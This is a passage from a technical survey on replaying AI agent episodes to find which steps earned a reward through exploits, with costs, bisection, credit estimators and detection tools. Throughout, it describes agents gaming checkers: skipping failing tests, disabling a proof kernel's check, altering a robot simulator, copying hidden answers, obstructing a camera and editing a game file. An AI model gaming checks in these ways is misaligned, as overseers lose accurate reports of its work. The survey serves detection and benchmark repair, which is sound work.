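Two continuations have many chances to diverge in a long episode. Surio and colleagues derive a minimum probability that the two stay identical. If the model's predictions in the two continuations differ by up to 0.1% at each of 1,000 later tokens, that minimum is only 14%. The agents in their study made at most four searches, and the tools always returned the same result for the same request. The method also requires control over how the model picks its tokens, which a provider's API may not offer.

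### What usually happens, and what would have happened in this run

Sampling several continuations with new random draws shows what usually happens after an action is changed, which statisticians call an *interventional* question. Reusing the original run's random draws comes closer to answering the *counterfactual* question of what would have happened in that particular run. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that a counterfactual question may have no unique answer, even if we know every probability.

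In their example, an action leads to one of four outcomes, and a different action would have changed the probabilities:

| Outcome | Original action | Different action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

The original action led to outcome 2. A simulator could produce these probabilities by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and giving each outcome its own stretch of that range. If the stretches are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 means that the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the different action, a number between 0.25 and 0.5 produces outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it produces outcome 4 instead. Both simulators have the right probabilities, and no amount of data on outcomes could show which is correct.

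Outcome 3 is a strange answer, because the different action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call *counterfactual stability*, under which the outcome that occurred can change to another only if the different action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor. The Gumbel-max method satisfies this condition. In the example, it keeps outcome 2 with 77% probability and switches to outcome 4 with 23% probability. Oberst and Sontag present counterfactual stability as a plausible assumption and acknowledge that data can't test it.

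Randomness is a little easier to handle with an AI agent than in medicine, because the random numbers come from a program that the researcher can rerun. If the original run used Gumbel-max with recorded numbers, that program determines what the run would have done after a change. But a different sampling program with the same token probabilities might give a different answer, so a claim that this particular run would have failed without the exploit can depend on how the software samples tokens. Averaging over many continuations avoids this dependence, and the average is usually what a developer needs to judge whether removing an exploit would change how often the agent gets the reward.

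### How quickly do two runs drift apart?

Sharing random draws between the two branches is useful only while they face similar choices. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, give an idea of how soon the choices diverge. Their agent was built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and chose from a list of possible actions on live websites. They removed the action it had chosen at the first step, let it choose again and compared the new run with the original.

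| Steps after the change | Pairs choosing the same action | Overlap in the words on the two pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 22.2% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.67 |

Nearly three quarters of the pairs chose different actions at the next step. The overlap between pages rose again afterwards, so some runs may have returned to similar pages. Some divergence was unavoidable because the agent had to do something different at the first step. Live websites can also change by themselves. Aghzal and colleagues report no placebo replays, so it is unclear how often two unedited runs would have agreed.

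## How much does replay cost, and where should a limited budget go?

Most of the cost of a fresh continuation usually comes from the model's new decisions. Restoring the sandbox adds little if a system like DeltaBox can do it in milliseconds. The cost of analysing one episode is

cost = steps tested × arms × continuations per arm × average remaining length

where an arm is one version of the step, such as the original action or an alternative. Suppose a researcher tests all 50 steps of an episode, compares each action with four alternatives and runs 16 continuations per arm. That makes 50 × 5 × 16 = 4,000 continuations. The average one is half an episode long, so analysing a single episode takes as much work as running about 2,000. For the 64-turn software-engineering episodes that Zhang cites, the same design would take roughly 335 million tokens.

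Longer episodes have more steps to test and longer continuations, so the work grows with the square of the episode length. The last row below uses the median length of the reward-hacking transcripts in *Aligning Autoresearch*.

| Steps in the episode | Replays to remove each step once | Fresh continuations | Agent steps in those continuations | Replays to test every subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
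| 8 | 8 | 640 | about 2,560 | 256 |
| 50 | 50 | 4,000 | about 100,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 264 | 264 | 21,120 | about 2.8 million | about 3 × 10⁷⁹ |

Removing one step at a time and replaying the other recorded actions needs no model calls, so a researcher can start by testing every step this way. This test will miss steps that only gathered information and steps that had a backup. Testing every subset of steps would catch the ones with backups, but it is practical only for the shortest episodes.

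The estimate of half an episode per continuation is slightly low, because an agent rereads its history at every step, and the history gets longer as the episode goes on. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* reports that this history accounts for about 59.5% of an agent's estimated cost. If the history grows steadily, the average continuation costs about 60% of an episode, so the 4,000 continuations cost about as much as 2,400 episodes.

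### Testing blocks of steps first

Removing several steps at once can save replays. Suppose only one of 50 steps matters. Removing each step separately takes 50 replays. Removing blocks of five takes 15: ten to find the block that matters and five to find the step within it. If four important steps lie in four different blocks, the total rises to 30.

In the example episode, where half of the steps matter, removing steps in blocks makes the search longer. Removing the eight steps in pairs takes four replays, and three of them lose the reward. The six steps in those three pairs then need a replay each, for a total of ten replays, compared with eight if each step is removed individually from the start.

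Important steps are usually rarer than that. *VERSE* (2026), a system for improving the software that connects a model to its tools, replayed recorded commands to find small sets of steps that reproduce an outcome. The median successful run solved its task with only 4 of its 127 steps, and the median failed run reproduced its exact failure with 8 of 129. The agents themselves might have needed more steps, because the replays reused commands that had already been recorded.

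*TRIM* (2026), which shortens the code changes that agents make, also works from large to small, trying to remove whole sequences of edits before single edits. One version repeats the search until it can't remove anything more.

### Bisection

To find when the agent secured the reward, a researcher can use *bisection*, which programmers use to find the change that introduced a bug. The search tests the middle version of the program, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats. As *BISCEPTER* (2026) states, this assumes that every version before the faulty change passes the test and every version from that change on fails.

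The researcher restarts the agent from the middle step, checks whether the chance of success is already above some threshold, and then repeats the test on the half of the run where the chance crosses that threshold. For 50 steps this takes about six tests. At 16 continuations per test, that is about 96 continuations, compared with 800 for testing every step.

The assumption fails if the chance of success rises and falls. Suppose the agent finds the right fix at step 10, accidentally undoes it at step 20 and restores it at step 40. Bisection starts at step 25, where the agent would probably fail, so it discards the first half without testing the original discovery and settles on step 40. Bad luck can also send the search into the wrong half. If the true success rate is 60% and the threshold is 50%, there is about a 14% chance that fewer than half of 16 continuations will succeed.

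Shen and colleagues reduced both risks by starting with a coarse sweep. They ran eight continuations at every fifth step, and at every tenth after step 50. They then bisected up to three gaps in which the success rate fell by at least 0.25, and ran up to 32 continuations at each end of the largest drop. A further search located the point of no return. The whole procedure took about 276 continuations per failed run. Running 32 continuations at every step of an average 61-step run would take nearly 2,000.

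Recoveries were rare in the data, since only 2 of the 47 curves rose by more than the sampling error. But eight continuations per point would miss small recoveries, and all the curves came from failed runs. Successful runs may well contain more recoveries.

Shen and colleagues also simulated smaller versions of the search. Removing the extra continuations at the largest drop reduced the total to 147 continuations, but the search then found the exact step in only 16% of simulations instead of 28%. A sparser first sweep used 230 continuations and did as well as the full version. So a researcher with a limited budget should probably test fewer points in the sweep and keep the extra continuations for the promising ones.

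### Choosing suspects before replaying

A model can also read the transcript and name the steps worth testing. In *DoVer* (2025), a model forms hypotheses about what went wrong, and the program tests each by editing a message or plan and running the agents again from there. *FALAT* narrows the search by reading alone, starting with summaries of whole stages, then moving to summaries of single steps, and finally to the raw record.

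Models have done well on one version of this task and badly on another. In *VERSE*, a model proposed a set of steps that might reproduce a run's outcome, and a replay checked the proposal. The first proposal passed in 68.8% of cases for failed runs and 80.3% for successful ones. Delta debugging, by comparison, could need about 17,000 replays for 129 steps in the worst case. The model's proposals still had to be checked. In a 103-step run that failed 14 tests, two proposals failed the check because they reproduced only 5 of the failures, while another set of 12 steps reproduced all 14.

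Shen and colleagues simulated a search that started with the step GPT-6.1 Sol had named as the first mistake. The search accepted this step if the chance of success dropped there by at least 0.25, which happened in 40 of 940 simulations. Otherwise it continued as usual, so the average number of continuations fell only from 276 to 255.

*VERSE* accepts any set of steps that reproduces the outcome, even if a few are unnecessary, whereas Shen and colleagues needed to find one particular step. In most of their runs, the chance of success fell gradually, so there was often no large drop to find.

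If replay checks every step that a model flags, a wrong flag only wastes some replays, but a step the model misses is never tested. The best model in *Aligning Autoresearch* missed about 27% of the hacking commands, so it would be sensible to reserve part of the budget for steps that no model flagged.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, choose steps with a formula instead. While training a coding agent, they replay at most four steps per episode, with one alternative action and one continuation each. They favour steps where the model was unsure what to do:

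score = uncertainty × (1 + λ × tool type)

The tool-type score is 0 for reading files, 0.25 for running specific tests, 0.75 for shell commands and 1 for edits, and λ sets its weight. Using the recorded reward as the other arm of the comparison avoids running one continuation. Reusing the reward this way is less misleading here than when analyzing a single chosen run, because training uses both successful and failed runs.

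One replay per episode raised the trained agent's success rate by 2.2 percentage points and four raised it by 5.3, but sixteen raised it by only 5.6. Favoring edits when choosing which steps to replay may be a mistake. In the failed runs that Shen and colleagues studied, 81% of the largest drops came at steps where the agent only read something, and 6% came at edits. However, 75% of all steps were reads, and their method often missed the exact step.

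In experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues, replay increased training from 188 to 321 GPU-hours for the same number of original episodes. At equal training time on the same hardware, their agent still solved 41.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 36.7% without replay. In a smaller experiment, with one training run per setting, the agent solved 33.4% without replay and 36.2% with it. The result with replay fell to 34.8% when they doubled the overhead of restoring and replaying, and to 33.2% when they quadrupled it, which was no better than training without replay.

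### Comparing only the next decision

Continuations take a lot of compute because they run to the end of the episode. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) stop after one decision in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, a study of how an agent's software should store and present its history. When other evidence leaves the cause of a failure unclear, they go back to a chosen step, edit what the model sees there, and sample its next decision several times with and without the edit. They argue that, besides using a lot of compute, full reruns are hard to interpret because later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons.

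In the 50-step design, sampling 4,000 single decisions takes about as much work as running 80 episodes, while full continuations take as much as running 2,000. But a different decision may lead to the same reward, and an effect may show up only in a later decision. If a researcher hid the contents of the configuration file in step 2 of the example episode, the agent would probably still fix the bug next, and the difference would appear only in step 4, when the agent unlocks the file. So the researcher has to know which decision to look at, or sample several.

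### Predicting what a replay would find

A program can learn from replays of past episodes to predict which steps are worth replaying. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, do this for records of several agents working together. They turn each record into a graph whose nodes are events, such as messages, tool calls and writes to memory, and whose edges show how information passed between them. For each event, they compute 13 features, including how central it is in the graph, how new its content is and how uncertain the agent was. A set of decision trees then learns to rank events by how much changed when a replay left them out.

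The trained program can rank the events in a new record without any replays. On types of record absent from its training data, it scored 0.93 on a measure of how many of the most influential events a method places in its top five. A simpler linear formula scored 0.73, and a method that used 11.8 replays per record scored 0.91. Picking events at random scored 0.45, so this task was easier than finding one exploit among hundreds of steps.

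The result may not carry over to real agents. Cha and colleagues used deterministic replays that only removed events, and most of their records came from adapted question-answering, mathematics, summarisation and coding datasets. An event could also count as influential because it changed the course of the run, even if the outcome stayed the same. A new kind of exploit may not resemble anything in the training data.

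### PCCC-RL

PCCC-RL ("prefix-conditioned counterfactual credit") guards against a bad predictor by checking some predictions at random. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, developed it to train agents that answer questions by searching for passages, reading them and verifying claims. An answer earns a reward of 1 only if it is correct and cites the complete supporting evidence. For each batch of episodes, the method works as follows:

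1. A predictor trained on earlier batches estimates the credit *d* of every action, between −1 and 1.
2. The program gives each action a selection probability *q* of at least 0.05, and draws at random which actions to check.
3. For each selected action, it restores the earlier state twice. One branch repeats the action and the other takes an alternative. The same agent finishes both, and *D* is the first reward minus the second.
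4. It corrects the prediction:

estimate = d + (S / q) × (D − d)

S is 1 for a checked action and 0 for any other, so an unchecked action keeps its prediction. Dividing by q makes up for the errors in predictions that the program didn't check. If it checks one action in 20, it multiplies each error it finds by 20.

Suppose the prediction is 0.1, the selection probability is 0.05 and the observed difference is 1. The estimate is then 0.1 + (1 − 0.1) / 0.05 = 18.1, which is useless as a measure of a single action because credit can't exceed 1. But if the true credit is 1 and every replay shows a difference of 1, the estimate is 18.1 in 5% of draws and 0.1 in the other 95%. Its average is 0.05 × 18.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 1, the true credit.

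The estimate is correct on average, however bad the predictor is, as long as the program finalizes its predictions before it sees the replay results and divides by the probabilities it actually used to select actions. If it selected actions with probability 0.05 but divided by 0.1, half of the predictor's error would remain.

The noise around that average is

variance = σ² / q + (1/q − 1) × (d − Δ)²

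where Δ is the true credit and σ² is the variance of D. The first term comes from luck in the two continuations and the second from the predictor's error. In the worked case, the first term is 0 and the second is 19 × 0.81 = 15.4, a standard deviation of 3.9.

A better predictor reduces only the second term. Suppose the prediction of 0.1 is exactly right, but D equals 1 in 30% of replays, −1 in 20% and 0 in the rest. The first term is then 0.49 / 0.05 = 9.8, so the standard deviation is still 3.1. If the predictions are further from the true values than 0 is, predicting 0 for every action would work better.

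Training can tolerate so much noise because each update combines thousands of decisions. In Meng and colleagues' set-up, a batch had 512 episodes of roughly six actions each. A researcher who wants to explain one episode can't average over others, and should use the budget to run enough continuations from each of a few steps to reduce the noise.

### How PCCC-RL divides its budget

The program sets the selection probabilities to make the training update as accurate as possible for a given budget. Each action has a weight:

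w = (the action's influence on the update)² × expected value of (D − d)²

If c is the cost of the two continuations, the program has to minimise the sum of w/q over all actions, while keeping the expected cost, the sum of c × q, within the budget. The solution is

q = √[w / (η × c)], kept between 0.05 and 1

where the program adjusts η until the expected cost matches the budget. It checks an action twice as often if the weight is four times as large, and half as often if the continuations cost four times as much. In the main experiments, the continuations had a budget of 75% of the tokens in the original episodes, which was enough to check about 14% of the actions. The program can only estimate the weights from earlier batches. Bad estimates waste some of the budget but don't bias the credit.

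The program also has to draw the alternative action independently of the action the agent chose. Meng and colleagues give a simple example in which an agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward equals its choice. If the program always compared the chosen action with itself, every difference in reward would be 0 and the agent would learn nothing. When they let the alternative depend on the chosen action in a real training run, the score on one task fell by 1.5 points.

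### How accurate were the estimates, and did training improve?

Meng and colleagues measured accuracy in an artificial environment that was small enough to calculate the true credit at 2,000 decision points.

| Method | Credit error | Error in the training update |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | 0.116 | 0.098 |
| Correction with equal selection probabilities | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Correction with allocated probabilities | 0.067 | 0.068 |

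Equal probabilities gave slightly more accurate credit, but the allocated probabilities gave a more accurate update, which is what the formula is designed to produce. A biased version without the correction had the lowest update error (0.056), although its credit error was 0.092. So credit estimates that are correct on average don't guarantee the best update from a single batch.

The corrected credit errors are for averages of 256 repeated estimates at each decision point. Averaging that many divides random noise by 16, so a single corrected estimate would be off by about 1, which is much worse than the prediction it corrects.

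In the training experiments, agents built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered questions from HotpotQA and a similar benchmark, MuSiQue. With PCCC-RL, they gave a correct and fully supported answer to 56.71% of HotpotQA questions and 36.82% of MuSiQue questions. These results were 4.19 points (95% interval 2.87 to 5.58) and 3.86 points (2.63 to 5.13) higher than those of a baseline that had the same access to replays but used its fitted predictions without correcting them. PCCC-RL did better in all eight pairs of training runs on both tasks. On HotpotQA, the share of correct answers rose by only 0.8 points, so the improvement came almost entirely from correct answers being fully supported more often.

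Part of the gain came from the budget allocation. On MuSiQue, the full method scored about one point higher than a version with equal selection probabilities and 2.3 points higher than the predictor alone.

Several results make the advantage less certain:

- **Single updates:** When both methods made one update from identical replay records, PCCC-RL's advantage was 0.12 points on HotpotQA and 0.36 on MuSiQue, and both intervals included zero. The benefit seems to build up over many updates.
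- **A simpler method:** C3, which uses replay differences directly, was only 0.89 points behind on each of the two tasks. It was slightly ahead on a third question-answering task, and 3.5 points ahead in ALFWorld, where there were only three training runs per method.
- **Instability:** The 1% of decisions with the largest corrections carried about 26% of the total weight in the updates. In a stress test, 4 of 32 runs became unstable.
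- **Computation:** For the same amount of original experience, PCCC-RL took about twice as much computation as training without replay. At the largest amount of computation compared on MuSiQue, equal selection probabilities scored 39.5% and PCCC-RL 36.8%, though results varied by more than three points between runs.

The method also depends on the checker's accuracy. When Meng and colleagues made 20% of the training verdicts wrong, mostly by accepting bad answers, PCCC-RL scored 30.2% on MuSiQue, almost the same as the baseline's 30.1%. Random checks can correct the predictor's errors but not the checker's, because the same checker scores both branches. An action that exploits the checker gets a wrong verdict every time it works, so more replays would only give a more precise estimate of the reward it earns.

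## Can replay tell an exploit from honest work?

In the example episode, neither the removal effect nor the Shapley value distinguishes the honest bug fix (step 3) from the skipped tests (step 5). To tell them apart, a researcher needs information that the reward doesn't contain, such as a second measure of how well the agent did the task.

### Scoring each replay twice

In the example, a suitable second measure is the share of the ten tests that pass when none are skipped. After each replay, the researcher restores the original test configuration and runs every test.

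| Step removed | Reward | Share of the ten tests that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 2, 6 or 7 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 (fix the bug) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 (unlock the configuration) | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 (skip the failing tests) | 0 | 0.8 |
| 8 (submit) | 0 | 0.8 |

Removing the bug fix lowers both scores. Removing step 4 or 5 lowers only the reward, because unlocking a file and skipping two tests did not repair anything. The first row already shows that the reward overstates the agent's work, and the replays show which steps are responsible.

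Removing step 8 also lowers only the reward, although submitting is legitimate. Removing a step that renamed the output to the file name the checker expects would have the same effect. So the two scores can only identify steps that might be exploits, and someone still has to look at what each step did.

The test can also miss exploits. If the agent had fixed the bug and skipped the tests in one command, removing that command would lower both scores, so the command would look like honest work. The researcher would have to split it up, for instance by undoing one file change at a time. And if either of two exploits is enough to earn the reward, removing just one changes neither score.

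In a fresh continuation without step 5, the agent may see the two failures and repair them. The reward stays at 1, so the exploit seems to have had no effect, but the second score, the share of passing tests, rises from 0.8 to 1 because the agent now does the honest work that the exploit had replaced.

Farquhar and colleagues used a second score of this kind in a training experiment. A model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. They compared whole episodes and didn't replay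 single steps. If a researcher swapped in demanding tests and kept the recorded code, the reward would probably fall while the held-back score stayed the same, as with steps 4 and 5.

### When a second score doesn't help

Many tasks have no independent measure, and if a good one were easy to apply, the developer would probably have used it as the reward. But a measure that takes too much work to use in training, such as a careful human review, may still be practical for a few replays.

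The second measure can have the same flaw as the first. In the Lean episode that Zheng and colleagues describe, the checker rebuilt the whole project from scratch in a separate environment. It still accepted the invalid proof, because the setting that switched off the kernel's check was part of the submitted code. Repeating this procedure would give the same wrong answer.

In another of their cases, the agent had to write a program that made a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. When the checker ran the program, the program changed the checker's model of the robot, reducing the masses almost to zero and removing the damping in the joints. Almost any movement would then pass the physics checks. A second measure would have to check the movements the program produced against a clean copy of the model.

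Even a flawless second measure can't distinguish copying a correct answer from honest work. One agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers, converted them to the required format and passed all ten tests. Because the copied answer is correct, both scores drop if a replay without the download fails, just as they would if an honest step had been removed. If a task asks for a program, the researcher can run it on new data, but an answer alone leaves nothing further to test.

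### The obstructed camera

The agent in Farquhar and colleagues' grid world blocks a camera, which is a small example of an exploit that takes several steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this behaviour from the public code, so the grid world would be a convenient place to try replay.

Suppose each block the agent delivers earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends as soon as the camera detects a delivery. The designers want one block. The agent obstructs the camera and delivers two, for a reward of 2. The second score is 1 if the agent delivered exactly one block and 0 otherwise.

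| Part removed | Reward | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| Obstructing the camera | 1 | 1 |
| First delivery | 1 | 1 |
| Second delivery | 1 | 1 |

Each removal lowers the reward and raises the second score, so the table shows that something was wrong but doesn't identify the obstruction as the cause. Removing parts in pairs is more informative. With both the obstruction and the second delivery removed, the reward is still 1, the same as with only one of them removed. Each therefore adds to the reward only when the other is present, which fits Farquhar and colleagues' definition of multi-step reward hacking.

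The second score has to come from the simulator's record of where the blocks are, because a count made from the camera's footage would also miss the deliveries that the obstruction hides.

Removing a single move is also a problem in a grid world, because the agent would end up one square away from its recorded position and its later moves would go wrong for that reason alone. The researcher would have to remove the whole detour to the camera and put the agent back where the recorded moves continue.

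### Closing the loophole

A researcher can change the task instead of the agent's actions, so that the suspected exploit no longer works, and then replay the episode. In the example, the checker would count skipped tests as failures. The eight recorded actions then earn 0, so the reward depended on the flaw. If the agent had repaired all ten tests and skipped two of them anyway, the reward would still be 1.

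This doesn't separate exploits from honest work, because the honest bug fix also goes unrewarded. But it doesn't require a second measure of quality, and if two exploits rely on the same flaw, closing that flaw stops both.

Replay can also reveal a copied answer, depending on how the agent copied it. A command that copied the answer file will fail when replayed without the file. But if the agent read the file and typed the answer into a later command, that command still contains the answer and will earn the reward when replayed. The researcher then has to restart the agent from a point before it read the file.

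Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, use this approach to repair benchmarks. They make the smallest change that blocks the exploit, rebuild the task and replay the recorded exploit. They also check that the reference solution still gets full credit. Finally, they run new attempts and have language models judge any that pass. They distinguish two results:

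- **Route closure:** the recorded exploit no longer retrieves the protected information.
- **Empirical channel closure:** no new attempt reaches that information by any route, for a given set of agents and number of attempts.

They followed three tasks through this process. The first came from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. An agent had searched the project's version history, found the official fix and displayed it. When they removed the fix from the history, the recorded command failed, and new attempts passed honestly. The task's configuration also named the commit with the fix, but the benchmark's software never executed that field, so editing it would have changed nothing.

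In the second task, three models had downloaded a description of an industrial robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. They had found it in different repositories, so the researchers blocked all network access instead of individual addresses. Each model then got three new attempts, and only one of the nine attempts passed.

Replay wasn't enough to check the repair in the third task. The repair blocked the recorded command, so the loophole appeared closed on replay. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the sandbox, and one of seven new attempts read it. Replay only tests the route the agent took the first time, and a live agent may look for another.

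An exploit that earned the reward in one run may have been unnecessary for the task. Luo and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5 with its successor, Fable 5.1, on SWE-bench Pro. Fable 5 exploited 24 of the 36 tasks that both models passed, while Fable 5.1 exploited only 4, so Fable 5.1 passed at least 20 of those 24 tasks without a confirmed exploit. Fable 5 also exploited 12 of the 13 tasks that only it passed. However, these are two different models, and the researchers caution that their access to the version history may also have differed. Restarting the same model with the loophole closed would be a cleaner test of whether it needed the exploit.

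### What made the agent decide to cheat?

The replays described so far measure an action's effect on reward. Researchers can also measure its effect on cheating by restarting the agent from before and after the action and counting how often it goes on to cheat in each case. Gerson and Aditya did this with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in a two-week project for the MATS research programme.

The agent played tic-tac-toe on a 6×6 board against a program it couldn't beat without help. It gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or loss. The agent could exchange a set number of points for hints, or it could cheat, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. It first played a practice game, so it knew how strong the opponent was.

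The researchers took four o3 runs, two that ended in cheating and two in which o3 asked for a hint. For each action, they ran 20 continuations from just before it and 20 from just after it, and calculated

hint share = runs with a hint / (runs with a hint + runs with cheating)

An action that lowers this share pushes the agent towards cheating. In both cheating runs, the largest drop came when o3 tried to read the source code of the programs behind the game. In the two hint runs, the share rose most around when o3 began the practice game instead, in one of them from about 0.5 to 0.8 over several actions.

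The attempt to read the code failed because the researchers had compiled it, and o3 got only an error message. So the attempt can't have led to cheating by giving o3 useful information. Gerson and Aditya don't know why it had an effect. They raise the possibility that o3 had already expressed a wish to maximise its score without hints, and that this led it to try to read the code.

They call the evidence moderate. With 20 continuations on each side, the margin of error on a difference is about ±0.31 for shares near one half. The margin is wider in practice because continuations with neither a hint nor cheating don't count. The more convincing evidence is that the same choice, between inspecting the code and starting the practice game, stood out in all four runs.

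GPT-5 showed no such pattern in three runs. In one, the action with the largest effect was importing the hint program directly, which avoided the charge for hints. GPT-5 did not repeat this in 20 new draws, so the large effect is weak evidence of what usually leads it to cheat. Even from a fixed point after a lost practice game, GPT-5 cheated in only 43 of 200 continuations.

Adding a description of an event to an agent's history during replay may not influence the agent in the same way as the event itself. Losing the practice game made o3 more likely to cheat than winning did, but telling o3 in the prompt that it had lost had little effect.

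Gerson and Aditya measured how often the agent tried to cheat, not which actions earned points. They counted attempts whether or not they worked, and stopped a run as soon as the agent asked for a hint. The failed attempt to read the code made cheating more likely, but deleting it from a recorded-action replay would presumably leave the score unchanged. Likewise, reading the test configuration in step 2 of the example may have led the agent to cheat, while steps 4 and 5 earned the reward. A developer would want to find the steps that led to cheating in order to discourage it, and the steps that earned the reward in order to repair the checker.

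To find which action led to the decision to cheat, the researcher also has to recognise cheating in every continuation, and any mistakes affect the result. An action that looks suspicious may not have caused either the decision or the reward. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small model to detect hacks, then deleted one action at a time from 200 transcripts and measured how the model's suspicion score changed. In the hacked transcripts, about 54% of the total change came from the first fifth of the actions, where agents typically inspected the checker. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, the first successful exploit typically came late. The two sets of runs differ, but it is plausible that the actions that reveal an exploit are often not the ones that earn the reward. Deleting text from a transcript can't settle this, because it doesn't re-run anything.

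### Tracing influence on the score without replay

BenchShield, the system that Zheng and colleagues published in September 2026, follows the path from an agent's actions to its score. It records events in the software that runs the benchmark:

- hidden material becomes visible to the agent
- the agent changes something that only the checker should control
- a file passes from the agent to the checker
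- the checker runs on particular inputs
- the software reads the reward from a particular source
- the software releases logs or feedback

Fixed rules determine which events are allowed. Language models then judge what the rules can't cover, such as whether a submitted file contains copied answers.

The researchers tested BenchShield on 144 runs, including honest runs on tasks that had a loophole. They produced the exploit runs by replaying tool calls recorded from earlier agents. BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 runs (87.5%), and 121 of those verdicts (96%) were correct. It didn't clear any of the 60 exploit runs as fully checked, but it wrongly flagged three honest runs as exploits. If the runs without a verdict are counted as errors, accuracy falls to 84%.

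A language model that saw only the task, the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. But the researchers tested it on a separate sample of 40 transcripts, so its 36% isn't directly comparable with tracing's 96%. Other transcript readers have also done better, including the monitor in *Terminal Wrench* when it could see the agent's reasoning. In Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, the best model had an F1 score of 63 out of 100 when it could compare several transcripts, and 45 when it read them one at a time. Tracing probably does have an advantage, but a smaller one than the gap between 96% and 36% suggests.

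BenchShield's tracing records can show which route an influence took, even when two routes would earn the same reward and replay can't tell them apart. But they don't show whether the agent would have got the reward without the exploit. BenchShield also counts an attempted violation whether or not it affected the score. In one run it counted as a violation, an agent found an unprotected service that managed its sandbox and used it to write an answer into a protected folder. The checker rejected the file and the reward was 0.

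In the Lean run, the agent's abandoned edit to the build cache would also count as an attempt. Removing that edit in a replay should leave the reward at 1, but removing the command that switched off the kernel's check should lower it to 0.

Ineffective exploit attempts seem to be common. Annotators couldn't assign a known enabling condition to 43% of the exploits in Zheng and colleagues' collection, and roughly half of their notes on these describe attempts that relied on something the checker never used. *Incident-Arena* (2026) found that its broadest category of suspicious behaviour consisted mostly of actions that didn't affect the outcome. It counts an exploit as successful if a language-model judge gives the run a high suspicion score and the run earns the reward, but an agent may try an exploit and then solve the task anyway. Replaying the run without the exploit would show whether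 the reward depended on it.

When tracing uses fixed rules, a verdict takes less than two minutes and no model calls. With the language-model judges, a verdict costs $5 to $10. However, someone first has to adapt the benchmark to BenchShield's software.

### Could planted exploits test the method?

To measure how well replay finds exploit steps, researchers need episodes in which they already know which steps are exploits. One way to get them is to plant an exploit and log when the agent uses it.

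Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this in text games such as Wordle. They gave agents a simulated file system containing a hidden solution or source code with a deliberate bug. The software checks each action against the planted exploits, so it identifies the exact step without a human or language model judge.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extended the idea to 89 realistic programming and terminal tasks. Each sandbox has an "admin" folder with the reference solution and the hidden tests, and monitors log any access to these files as it happens. The researchers released the environments and 2,225 recorded runs.

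A test of replay could work like this:

1. Plant an exploit in a task that the agent can't solve honestly.
2. Keep the runs that earned the reward, and note which step the monitor flagged.
3. Remove each step in turn and measure the reward and a second score.
4. Count how often the flagged step lowers only the reward, and how often an honest step does.

The first condition is necessary because the monitor records access, and the reward may not have depended on that access. In one of the released runs, Claude Opus 5 was trying to crack a password with a long list of common passwords. It looked up the method in the reference solution, then set out to do the cracking itself. It might have found the method without the reference solution.

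A recorded-action replay would catch some of the exploits in the recorded runs but miss others. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the reference solution into place with a single command, so removing that command removes the solution. In another, it read the solution and then wrote a new file with the same logic. The flagged step is the reading, and removing it from the replay changes nothing because the later command already contains the copied code.

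Planted exploits may also be easier to find than natural ones. In runs where the prompt warned against hacking only in general terms, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, much earlier than the typical first attempt in Zheng and colleagues' collection. Accuracy on planted exploits could therefore overstate how well replay works on exploits that agents find themselves. The monitors also miss any exploit that the researchers didn't plant, so an unflagged step may not be honest.

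No published study seems to have used such environments to test whether replay finds the right step. Both hack-verifiable studies measured how often agents cheat. Li and colleagues know which commands they inserted into their 128 altered transcripts, but they used the transcripts to test models that read them. Before anyone could use these transcripts for replay, they would have to confirm that the inserted commands run and earn the reward.

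*Terminal Wrench* offers 331 tasks with known loopholes and 3,632 exploit runs, but its labels apply to whole runs rather than individual steps. In the most common type of exploit, with 2,243 runs, the solution passes all the tests without any meaningful logic. The exploit may then be the solution itself, so there is no separate step to find. Removing the command that wrote the solution would lower the reward, while a good second score would stay near zero, but each task would need its own second score.

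Planted exploits could also help explain why agents cheat repeatedly. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, those that read the hidden answer once almost always did so again. Roth, Samanta and colleagues call this behaviour addictive, but some series may have been more prone to cheating from the start. A researcher could test this by restarting a series just before the first cheat, hiding the answer file for that game only, and counting how often the model cheats in later games.

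## How reliable are the credits, and do they improve training?

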